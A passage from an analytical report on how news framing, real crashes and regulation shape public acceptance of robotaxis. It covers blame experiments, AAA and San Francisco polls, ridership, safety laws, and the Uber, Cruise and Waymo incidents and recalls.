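| Blame on the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Blame on the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Blame on other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who wanted no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Readers who would revoke the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support for more policing | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
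| Support for safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Support for a campaign on how to cross safely | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |

Changing the grammar moved about 4.5 percentage points of blame from the pedestrian to the driver. That is about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect. The change reduced the pedestrian's share by 9%, much less than the 30% in the American experiment. The dark clothing may explain part of the difference.

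The report with context had a much larger effect, reducing the pedestrian's share of the blame by 15.7 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with the usual wording. But it also left out a statement that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian, and added that drivers on that street often broke the speed limit. Speeding is a good reason to blame the driver more, so much of this effect may come from the information rather than the framing.

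Two of the American results did not replicate in Germany. Adding context slightly reduced blame on the driver in the United States but raised it by another 7 points in Germany. This may be because the German report mentioned speeding drivers, while the American one mentioned fast traffic and poor lighting.

German support for safer street design rose by about 6 points, and support for a street layout with less parking and fewer crashes rose by about 4, but neither increase was statistically significant. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola nevertheless say that support for structural measures increased. The context did significantly raise support for policing and lower support for the campaign. Those changes may partly reflect political differences between the groups, because 19% of the people who read the context supported the far-right AfD, compared with 24% and 27% in the other groups.

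The results on punishment were mixed too. Readers given the context were more likely than readers of the usual wording to want the driver to lose his licence, but they chose a shorter ban on average (2.3 years instead of 2.7).

Readers in both teams' experiments blamed the driver more when the report named the driver as the actor. This suggests that such wording implies fault, although both teams argue that it doesn't have to. The experiments can't show which wording is fairest, because the crashes were invented and had no correct division of blame.

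### Experiments with driverless cars

*The effects of positive and negative information on consumers' willingness to ride* (Anania, Rice and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more willing to ride in a driverless vehicle after hearing positive information about it, and less willing after hearing negative information. A second study had similar results, though the effect differed between Indians and Americans. Because good and bad news contain different facts, these studies show that people respond to what they learn, but don't isolate the effect of wording.

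In the experiment closest to a real crash report, 600 drivers from Britain and Hong Kong read one of two invented reports about a driverless car that had killed a pedestrian (Wong, 2019, *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*). One described the victim and the crash in detail, and ended with a sentence saying that driverless cars had greatly reduced accidents and deaths. The other described the car's technology, gave figures for the reduction, and said this was only the second accident involving a driverless car that year.

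People who read about the victim rated the safety of driverless cars 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who read the statistics rated it 2.90. The choice of report explained only about 1% of the variation in the ratings. People's general optimism about technology, which Wong measured before they read the reports, was associated with about 12% of it.

Both averages were below the midpoint of 3, so the statistics did not persuade people that the cars were safe. Wong concludes that trust is hard to restore once damaged, but the experiment can't show that the reports damaged it. Every group read crash news, and Wong did not ask participants beforehand how safe they thought the cars were. The experiment also didn't include a crash caused by a human driver, so it doesn't show whether the same report would hurt a robotaxi's reputation more than a human driver's.

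Comparisons with human drivers can also make driverless cars look worse. In the experiment in *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022), the negative text listed 9.1 accidents per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for human-driven cars. That is more than twice the human rate, whereas the insurance institute's 2026 study put Waymo's rate at about a third of the human rate. A reporter who adds a comparison should therefore check that the figures are current and count the same kinds of crash.

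Experiments comparing AI and human drivers have found opposite effects on blame. *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (Hong, Wang and Lanz, 2020) found that people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same crash. But in *From Trolley to Autonomous Vehicle* (2016), Americans held an at-fault self-driving car less responsible than an at-fault human driver. Both experiments changed who was driving, which is a fact about the crash rather than a choice of wording. Neither compared "Waymo hits pedestrian" with "Robotaxi hits pedestrian", so they don't show whether naming the company matters.

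A study of factory robots offers related evidence. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed about 1,150 Germans a positive or negative newspaper article about robots that work alongside people. For example, one positive article said that robots would reduce serious injuries by 30%, and its negative counterpart said that they would increase them by 30%. Readers clearly noticed the difference in tone, but their opinions of the robots differed little. They rated the robots' overall value at 60% after a positive article and 57% after a negative one.

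### One crash, four headlines

Suppose an empty robotaxi from Northway, an invented company, hits a woman crossing Elm Street and breaks her leg. The police have not decided who was at fault. The table gives four accurate headlines and their predicted effects, based on the experiments.

| Headline | What the evidence predicts | Where it predicts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine as actor: "Northway robotaxi hits woman on Elm Street" | Slightly more blame on the robotaxi and less on the woman than with the second headline | Whether readers blame the car, its software or Northway |
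| Neutral involvement: "Woman hurt in crash involving robotaxi" | Slightly less blame on the robotaxi and more on the woman | Whether "involving" makes readers suspect the robotaxi even if it did nothing wrong |
| Isolated event: "Mother of two was walking home when robotaxi hit her" | Slightly lower ratings of robotaxi safety than with the fourth headline | Support for suspending the service |
| Comparative rates: "Robotaxi hits woman; fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers" | Slightly higher ratings of robotaxi safety, though perhaps still below the midpoint | Blame for this crash, and willingness to ride |

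The predictions about blame assume that readers treat a robotaxi as they treat a human driver, but no experiment described here tested this. The researchers changed whole articles, so changing only the headline would probably have even smaller effects.

The second headline shows why results from ordinary crashes may not carry over to robotaxis. Vague wording tends to protect the driver of an ordinary car by leaving the driver out, but it could make a robotaxi seem more at fault. When an SUV threw a man into a slow-moving Waymo in Dallas, "crash involving Waymo" was accurate but drew attention to the vehicle that had contributed least to the crash.

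Adding context could also help or harm the company. The fourth headline compares the fleet with human drivers, but a reporter could write "Third pedestrian hit by a Northway robotaxi this year". That is also thematic framing, and it presents the crash as one of a series with a common cause. Context can shift blame from the driver to the street in an ordinary crash, but in a robotaxi crash it might shift blame from one car to the whole fleet. The German experiment suggests that the choice of facts matters more than whether a report includes context.

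### Does crash news change the safety factor people demand?

No published study appears to have compared how much safer than human drivers people require robotaxis to be before and after reading crash news. Experiments have shown that framing changes blame and attitudes, but not that it changes this threshold.

Blame and the required safety factor need not change together, because blame concerns one crash while the safety factor concerns a rate over many miles. Someone could blame a robotaxi for hitting a pedestrian and still think robotaxis are safe enough if they are five times as safe as human drivers.

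The closest test is the experiment on overconfidence, in which reading a text about driving skill did not significantly change how safe people required self-driving cars to be. A story about a death might have a different effect.

Researchers could adapt the survey behind the "four to five times" figure to find out. Its respondents read road-death statistics, a kind of thematic framing, before answering. The new version could give one group those statistics, another a report about a person killed by a robotaxi, and a third a similar report about a person killed by a human driver.

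Even a small effect on acceptance could mean a large change in k, because acceptance in that survey changed so slowly with risk. If a news report lowered acceptance by the same amount at every death rate, and left the standard for human drivers unchanged, the fitted line for self-driving cars, with its slope of 0.072, implies that:

new k ÷ old k = e^(fall in share accepting ÷ 0.072)

A fall of five percentage points would double the required k, for example from 5 to 10. This shows how sensitive the survey measure is, but it is not evidence that crash news would cause such a fall. To detect a five-point change reliably, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group if each person answered one question, far more than the original survey had.

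### How long the effects last

The experiments on crash reports measured people's reactions soon after they read a single article. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola call for further research on repeated exposure. Small effects could add up if most articles used the same wording, or they could cancel out if people read competing accounts.

There is some evidence that wording can have a lasting effect on memory. Ralph and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which people watched films of car crashes and estimated the cars' speed. They gave higher estimates when the question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to remember broken glass, although the films had shown none. Ralph and colleagues also cite research showing that wording affects blame even among people who saw the event themselves. A company that releases a crash video therefore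 can't assume it will cancel the effect of a headline.

Direct experience may matter more than what people have read. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports an experiment with about 70 people. Just after participants read information about risk, it explained 43% of the variation in their trust. They then judged an automated car that drove either with or without errors. The car's performance explained 55% of the variation in how risky they thought it was, while the earlier information had no detectable effect on this. The first figure is for trust and the second for perceived risk, so they don't prove that the information had stopped affecting trust. But they suggest that crash news may matter less to people who regularly see robotaxis drive well than to people who know them only from the news.

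### When the company writes the message

Companies try to influence opinion through advertising as well as through their statements after crashes. Penn State describes research on driverless car advertisements featuring celebrities such as LeBron James. The celebrities had little effect on most people, though they increased excitement among those who already liked new technology. People's emotions about the cars themselves had more influence on whether they were willing to share the road with them.

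That research doesn't show how people respond to a company's account of a crash. Such an account may influence them mainly through the news. Ralph and colleagues think local reporters rely heavily on police reports because they are short of time. After a robotaxi crash, reporters may rely on the company's account in the same way, since the company often has the most detailed record of what happened.

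After the Santa Monica crash, for instance, Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Like the fourth headline, this statement makes a comparison with human driving, but it concerns a single crash and comes from a company with an interest in the answer. Readers might discount it because of its source. Researchers could test this by attributing the same sentence to the company, the police or an independent investigator.

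## Public opinion and ridership after real crashes

Invented news reports have only small effects on how safe people think driverless cars are. The effects of real crashes are harder to study because researchers can't control who hears about them, but pollsters have asked Americans similar questions for years. Nationally, fear of driverless cars rose after the fatal Uber crash in 2018 and barely changed after the Cruise crash in 2023. In San Francisco, where the Cruise crash happened, support for robotaxis was much higher two years later.

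### National polls before and after crashes

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In late 2017, 63% said they would. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that the figure was 73% by April 2018. Between the two polls, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and a Tesla with driver assistance was in a fatal crash.

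| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Notorious crash shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber test car, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 |
| 2025 | 61% | |

Earlier figures make it less clear that the crashes caused the 2018 rise in fear. Gajanan (2017), in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, reported that 78% were afraid in early 2017, a year before the Uber death. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 and then rose by 10. Most of the rise lasted until AAA's next survey, which found 71% still afraid. AAA blamed high-profile accidents, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*.

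A larger rise in fear came before the Cruise crash. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports a 13-point rise in AAA's 2023 survey. AAA usually publishes its results in February or March, so the interviews probably ended months before the October crash. In the same survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot to drive a car without supervision, so some respondents may have been reacting to news about cars with driver assistance.

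The first survey after the Cruise crash found slightly less fear than the one before it, and by 2025 the share of people who were afraid was 61%, according to Particle.news' *Majority of Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars, AAA Survey Finds*. AAA interviewed 888 adults that year, with a margin of error of 4.4 points (Kelley Blue Book). If its other samples were about as large, the margin of error for a change between two surveys is about 6 points. The rises of 10 and 13 points are too large to be chance, but either of the two falls since 2023 could be chance on its own.

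Other national surveys show little movement or a slow decline. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) rates vehicle owners' comfort with self-driving vehicles out of 100. The score was 37 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 again in April 2026, when the company surveyed 2,898 people. Between the last two surveys, a Waymo car killed a cat, others stalled in a power cut, and another hit a child. In a Gallup poll in October 2025, 19% of Americans said they would own or lease a driverless car, the same as in 2018, but the share who thought driverless cars were the safest option had fallen from 18% to 13%.

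The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers each summer for *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), the longest series. Drivers became less comfortable with driverless taxis, buses and private cars but more comfortable with driverless trains, so general distrust of automation doesn't fully explain the drop. The foundation suggests that coverage of crashes and risky behaviour by robotaxis may have raised doubts, but it did not compare drivers who had seen such coverage with those who had not. It also asked about cars that can drive themselves anywhere at any time, which no robotaxi can do.

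The foundation got answers from the same 316 drivers at the start and end of the period. More than half of those who first wanted a car that drives itself later preferred less automation. But about half of those who first wanted little or no automation later preferred more. Many people may therefore just have moved towards more moderate preferences.

There is no good national before-and-after comparison for the Waymo incidents of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is a daily brand survey, in which Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 but more of them considered using it (YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*).

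### San Francisco before and after the Cruise crash

GrowSF, a local advocacy group that favours robotaxis, asked San Francisco voters before and after the Cruise crash whether they supported letting driverless vehicles operate on the city's roads and carry passengers. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). Opposition fell from 51% to 29%, and strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. The second survey reached 802 voters and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the change.

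Voters came to support robotaxis before the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. Waymo's safety multiple (k) for injury crashes in San Francisco is about 10 by its own estimate and about 4 by the insurance institute's. Few voters would have known either figure, but 30% of supporters said in their own words that the cars were safer than human drivers, and another 16% said they were safer than ride-shares.

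The crash may still have reduced support for a time, and GrowSF has no figures for the months just after it that would show a fall and recovery. Cruise also stopped operating, so by 2025 people were mostly judging Waymo. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents involving Cruise. The first survey may also have been taken when support was unusually low. It came a month after a six-and-a-half-hour state hearing at which hundreds of residents testified for and against robotaxis (AllSides, *San Francisco’s robotaxi experiment is getting out of hand*, 2023).

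In 2026, after the power cut, a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, republished by Mass Transit, found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. This doesn't show a drop from the 67% support in GrowSF's poll, because GrowSF asked about permission to operate and made people with mixed feelings choose a side. Progressives and moderates live with the same cars and the same crash rate, but their opinions differed widely. Among progressives, 25% were favourable and 30% unfavourable, compared with 54% and 10% among moderates.

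### Exposure and experience

People who live near robotaxis, or have ridden in one, view them much more favourably than other Americans do. The first two rows of the table come from a survey of more than 3,000 people, which Kothari describes in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*. The last row comes from Batur and Pendyala's survey of 8,567 adults, reported in *America meets the self-driving car*.

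| Question (2026) | More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis should be legal | 52% in Waymo's service areas | 34% elsewhere |
| Would let their children ride | 30% of parents in those areas | 12% of parents elsewhere |
| Extremely or very comfortable riding (Pew) | 40% of riders | 5% of non-riders |
| Comfortable riding alone (Batur and Pendyala) | 72% of riders | 21% of non-riders |

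Living near robotaxis doesn't always make people trust them. LABarometer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026), a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people, found that only 9% of Los Angeles County residents rated driverless taxis safe from accidents. (The survey is unrelated to the insurance institute's study of the same title.) That was the lowest rating for any form of transport, though ride-hailing with a driver got only 12% and the difference could be chance. Waymo also chooses which cities to enter, and people there may have liked new technology before the cars arrived.

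Self-selection is a bigger problem when comparing riders with non-riders. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older. The rate was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. Younger, more educated people would probably be more comfortable than average with self-driving cars even if they had never ridden in one.

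In Pew Research Center's survey, 60% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were less than very comfortable. Even if riding caused the whole difference between riders and non-riders, most Americans would still be less than very comfortable after taking a ride. The real effect of riding is probably smaller, because the people most afraid of the cars have not tried them.

A field trial can reduce this problem, because people ride at the researchers' invitation instead of seeking out the service. In China, Liu, Xu and Zhao (2019) surveyed 300 participants in road tests of a self-driving car. Acceptance depended on both how people felt about the ride and their reasoned judgement of the car, according to a summary in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, by Rafe and Das. This helps explain how riders form an opinion, but it doesn't show how much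 safer than human drivers they would require the car to be. People who agree to join a road test may also be less afraid than those who refuse. A stronger test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders, then ask everyone how safe a robotaxi must be.

### What half a million rides a week show

Waymo was giving nearly half a million paid rides a week in January 2026, according to Kothari, and has since passed that number. Its record falls far short of a hundredfold safety gain, so its passengers don't insist on proof of one. In China, passengers ride with Baidu's Apollo Go even though nobody can calculate its k.

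Ridership is nevertheless a poor guide to the k that passengers want, because the risk of death on one trip is so small. At the 2025 death rate, a five-mile trip with a human driver has about a 1 in 18 million chance of involving a death. With k = 5, the chance is 1 in 91 million. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the value the US Department of Transportation uses, that reduction is worth about 57 cents per trip, and going from k = 5 to k = 100 is worth another 14 cents. A slightly lower fare or a shorter wait could outweigh either amount, so someone who wants k = 5 and someone who would accept k = 1 may book the same ride.

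Passengers also choose robotaxis for reasons other than crash safety. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 Americans, 45% chose not having to tip as an advantage of driverless taxis over those with drivers, 40% chose availability at all hours and only 17% chose fewer accidents. In Los Angeles, 21% of women rated driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. Men rated the two about equally. A woman who takes a Waymo home at night may be accepting what she sees as a higher crash risk in return for a lower risk of assault.

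Robotaxi passengers are still a small and unusual group. Only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a robotaxi in the previous year, while 28% had used Uber or Lyft. YipitData (2026) compared the receipts of 268 people who had started using Waymo with those of 9,493 Uber customers in the same cities who had not. In the first half of 2025, the Waymo group averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips each and the others averaged 12.9. A year later, Uber trips had fallen by about 13 to 14% in both groups. The receipts therefore don't show that people were giving up human drivers for Waymo, and some may have been adding robotaxi rides to the ones they already took.

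Waymo's rides in California rose by 50% in the year to September 2026, despite the power cut and the Santa Monica crash. But the company was also adding cars, so this growth doesn't show that crashes did not affect demand. If more people want rides than the fleet can carry, some customers can leave without reducing the number of rides. Waiting times, or repeat bookings by the same customers in the weeks around a crash, would be better evidence.

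### People who never chose the service

Polls give some idea of what pedestrians and cyclists will accept, which ridership doesn't show. In YouGov's poll, 62% said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. Batur and Pendyala found that 22% would be comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car. By contrast, Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

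Most people don't believe that robotaxis are safer than human drivers, so these fears don't show that the public has applied a fivefold standard and decided that the cars fall short. When YouGov asked which was currently safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. For a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the figures were 61% and 11%. Someone who thinks robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers would oppose them even if they required only equal safety (k = 1). Some of the opposition that looks like a demand for extreme safety may therefore be disbelief, which better evidence could reduce without any change in the cars.

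How much risk people will accept also depends on who is in the car. In JD Power's survey, 54% of respondents had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% would trust one to transport children, even though the vehicle's crash rate is the same on both errands.

People can also influence robotaxis as voters. In YouGov's poll, 31% supported allowing driverless taxis in their city or town, 51% opposed it, and 71% wanted more regulation. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and riders were about as likely to think so as non-riders. Riding in a robotaxi may make people trust the cars more without making them want less control over the company.

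People often support robotaxis only on certain conditions. Torontonians would accept testing by Waymo only if a human driver stayed behind the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). Texans liked the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles*). Neither group's conditions specify how many times safer than human drivers robotaxis must be.

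### Does bad human driving make people want robots?

In April 2026, Rafe and Das reported that seeing a lot of dangerous driving did almost nothing to increase support for driverless cars among 5,410 Americans whom Pew had surveyed in August 2024. If public tolerance depended mainly on the comparison with human drivers, people who see more dangerous driving should be more supportive.

People who were about one standard deviation more worried about local driving rated AI drivers 0.012 points higher on a four-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Their worry was associated with a 0.037-point increase, but their less favorable view of AI in general offset 0.025 points of it.

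The study is weaker evidence about *worsening* driving than its title implies, because it measured how serious people thought problems such as speeding and drunk driving were at the time, not whether they had grown. Everyone also answered only once, so the results can't show what would happen if driving in a town got worse. Concern about local driving was more strongly linked to favourable ratings of AI as a news writer (0.073) than as a driver, which suggests the link has little to do with road safety. A company that reminds people how badly others drive could expect a very small gain in support at most.

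### Jobs, blocked streets and vandalism

Some objections would remain even if robotaxis never crashed. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose job losses for human drivers, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. Privacy was a minor issue, with 26% thinking a driverless taxi offered more privacy and 15% thinking it offered less. A University of California San Diego study of an older survey, from late 2021, also found that most Americans expected job losses and that many thought driverless cars could worsen inequality (HealthDay (2026)).

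Britons were the most wary nationality in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. They most feared job losses, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026).

Jobs also motivate much of the organised opposition. Unions representing drivers do a lot of the lobbying for tighter rules in San Francisco, according to Mass Transit, and GrowSF mentions a Teamsters-backed rally against robotaxis there. Union leaders may raise safety too, since it is more persuasive to people who don't drive for a living. A higher k could weaken the safety argument, but it would not protect anyone's job, and a safer fleet might replace drivers sooner.

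Apart from crashes, people complain that robotaxis block streets, which is also a safety problem when a stalled car delays an ambulance. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually. City supervisors held a hearing about it the following March. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, complains that robotaxis add to traffic by driving around empty and tend to park in bike lanes.

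Vandalism is harder to interpret because the motive is often unknown. The people who put traffic cones on robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023 were protesting the cars. But a December 2026 InsideEVs headline described a man in Denver who had been throwing eggs at Waymo's cars for months. An attack like that could come from fear, anger about jobs or boredom. One person can also attack many cars, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of how many people object.

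## How crashes lead to suspensions, recalls and new rules

A regulator or the company that runs robotaxis can take them off the road, but residents who dislike them can't do so themselves. In the best-known American cases, officials acted on a death, a company's failure to tell the whole truth, and repeated mistakes by the same software. They did not cite a crash rate as their reason. Publicity clearly prompted one federal investigation, but its role in the other cases is harder to establish.

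### What the law requires

No law in the table requires a robotaxi to be a set number of times as safe as a human driver.

| Jurisdiction | Main safety requirement | Required k |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | At least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | No number |
| Germany | Obeys traffic law, avoids harm and can stop safely, with a person able to switch it off | No number |
| European Union | No unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven transport | No number, but an optional guide of one death per 10 million hours |
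| United States | No defect that creates an unreasonable risk | No number |
| California | A permit, which the state can restrict or suspend if the cars prove unsafe | No number |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and making the roads safer overall. British courts use almost the same phrase to decide whether someone drove carelessly, so a drunk or distracted driver falls short of that standard. The Law Commission, which advised on the law, had also consulted on an easier test, whether the cars would be safer than the average driver.

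The British standard implies a k above 1, but probably not a very high one. Koopman's estimate for unimpaired American drivers suggests that a car only as safe as those drivers would have a k of about 2. That is a rough guide at best, because British roads are safer than American ones and a sober driver can still be careless.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires that a car be able to obey traffic law, give human life priority over property when it can't avoid all harm, and stop safely when it reaches the limits of its abilities. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch it off remotely. The law sets no figure for the ethics commission's positive risk balance.

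The EU comes closest to setting a numerical standard. A note in its Regulation 2022/1426 suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target for putting a driverless system on the market, though manufacturers may use another method if they can show that the risk is reasonable. At an average of 30 mph, the target equals one death per 300 million miles, about 3.3 times as safe as American driving in 2025. At 15 mph, which is more realistic for a city taxi, it equals one death per 150 million miles, or about 1.6 times as safe.

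US federal law doesn't require self-driving software to pass a driving test. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but no set number of crashes triggers a penalty. The reporting requirement doesn't cover traffic violations that don't involve a crash, so NHTSA may first hear of them from the police, a school or the news.

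California also requires permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate ones for testing with a driver, testing without one and public service, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge fares. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, but only six have received permits to test without one and three for driverless public service.

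New DMV rules announced in April 2026 set stricter safety criteria for permits, set standards for remote staff and require broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes. A company that ignores such an order risks its permit, even if its cars rarely crash. The rules also let police cite driverless cars. San Franciscans had complained in 2023 that officers could not do so.

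### Why a safer fleet can still have a defect

Under American law, a vehicle that doesn't work as it should can be defective even if its overall safety record is good. In a 1975 case about the wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, and that "significant" means more than a trivial number. By the same reasoning, Waymo can't excuse its cars for driving past stopped school buses by showing that they rarely hit anyone.

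This makes sense even for a very safe fleet, because without a recall the same fleet would usually keep driving with the fault. Suppose robotaxis have a k of 5 and one fault causes 2% of their crashes. Fixing it raises k only to about 5.1, a change too small to see in the crash data. But if the fix costs little, there is no good reason to let those crashes continue. A fault that hasn't yet caused a crash doesn't affect k at all.

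A robotaxi recall is also less drastic than it sounds. The company owns every car and usually corrects the fault with new software, so it may finish the repair before it files the recall paperwork. The number of vehicles recalled mostly reflects how many run the software, not how many have shown the fault. For example, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in May that Waymo was recalling 3,791 driving systems because the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water.

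### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict where she was going.

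Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash.

Uber stopped testing the next day. Tempe's police chief at first suggested that the company was probably not at fault. The police released video from the car on March 21, and news outlets around the world showed it. Five days later Governor Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber's test cars to Arizona, suspended the company's testing there. He wrote that he had found the video "disturbing and alarming". This is unusually direct evidence that footage influenced an official, though the death alone gave him reason to act.

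Ducey does not appear to have based his decision on crash rates. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, so one death put their fatality rate far above the human average, but one death is too few to establish a reliable rate. Ducey also did not treat the crash as evidence against every company. Waymo kept testing in Arizona and opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December.

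In 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause of Uber's 2018 crash in Arizona was the safety driver's distraction. It also blamed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's weak oversight, and recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. Federal regulation changed little in the three years after the crash, even though it was one of the industry's most heavily covered. When NHTSA introduced crash reporting in 2021, it still did not require the safety assessments.

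Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a rival developer.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already under investigation by the DMV before its most serious crash. In August 2023, a week after it won permission to expand its paid service in San Francisco, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation. In September, Cruise announced that its cars had been in 65% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles, which is a k of about 3.

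On October 2, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman whom a human driver had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

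The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing, because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The crash had been in the news for three weeks by then, so publicity alone had not stopped the service. But the DMV's two reasons are hard to separate, because the dragging that Cruise left out was also the most alarming thing its car had done.

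Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The company later paid a $112,500 settlement with the CPUC, a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

These sums were trivial for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand. This was a commercial decision, but Cruise's handling of the crash had made its position much worse. The suspension had set Cruise back more than a year while Waymo, which kept its permits, was growing.

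### Waymo and stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on October 17, and its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the reason. NHTSA knew of only one incident and no crash. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so investigators thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

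In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to software it released on August 20. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. The new software changed how they predicted other road users' movements, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

Waymo says its own monitoring found the earliest known case, which also happened on September 22. Its engineers identified the cause in October, its safety committee approved a fix on October 30, and every affected car had the new software by November 17. The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions. That is about one citation every four days or, at two million miles a week, one per 1.2 million miles, which is more than most people drive in a lifetime.

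After the fix, Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

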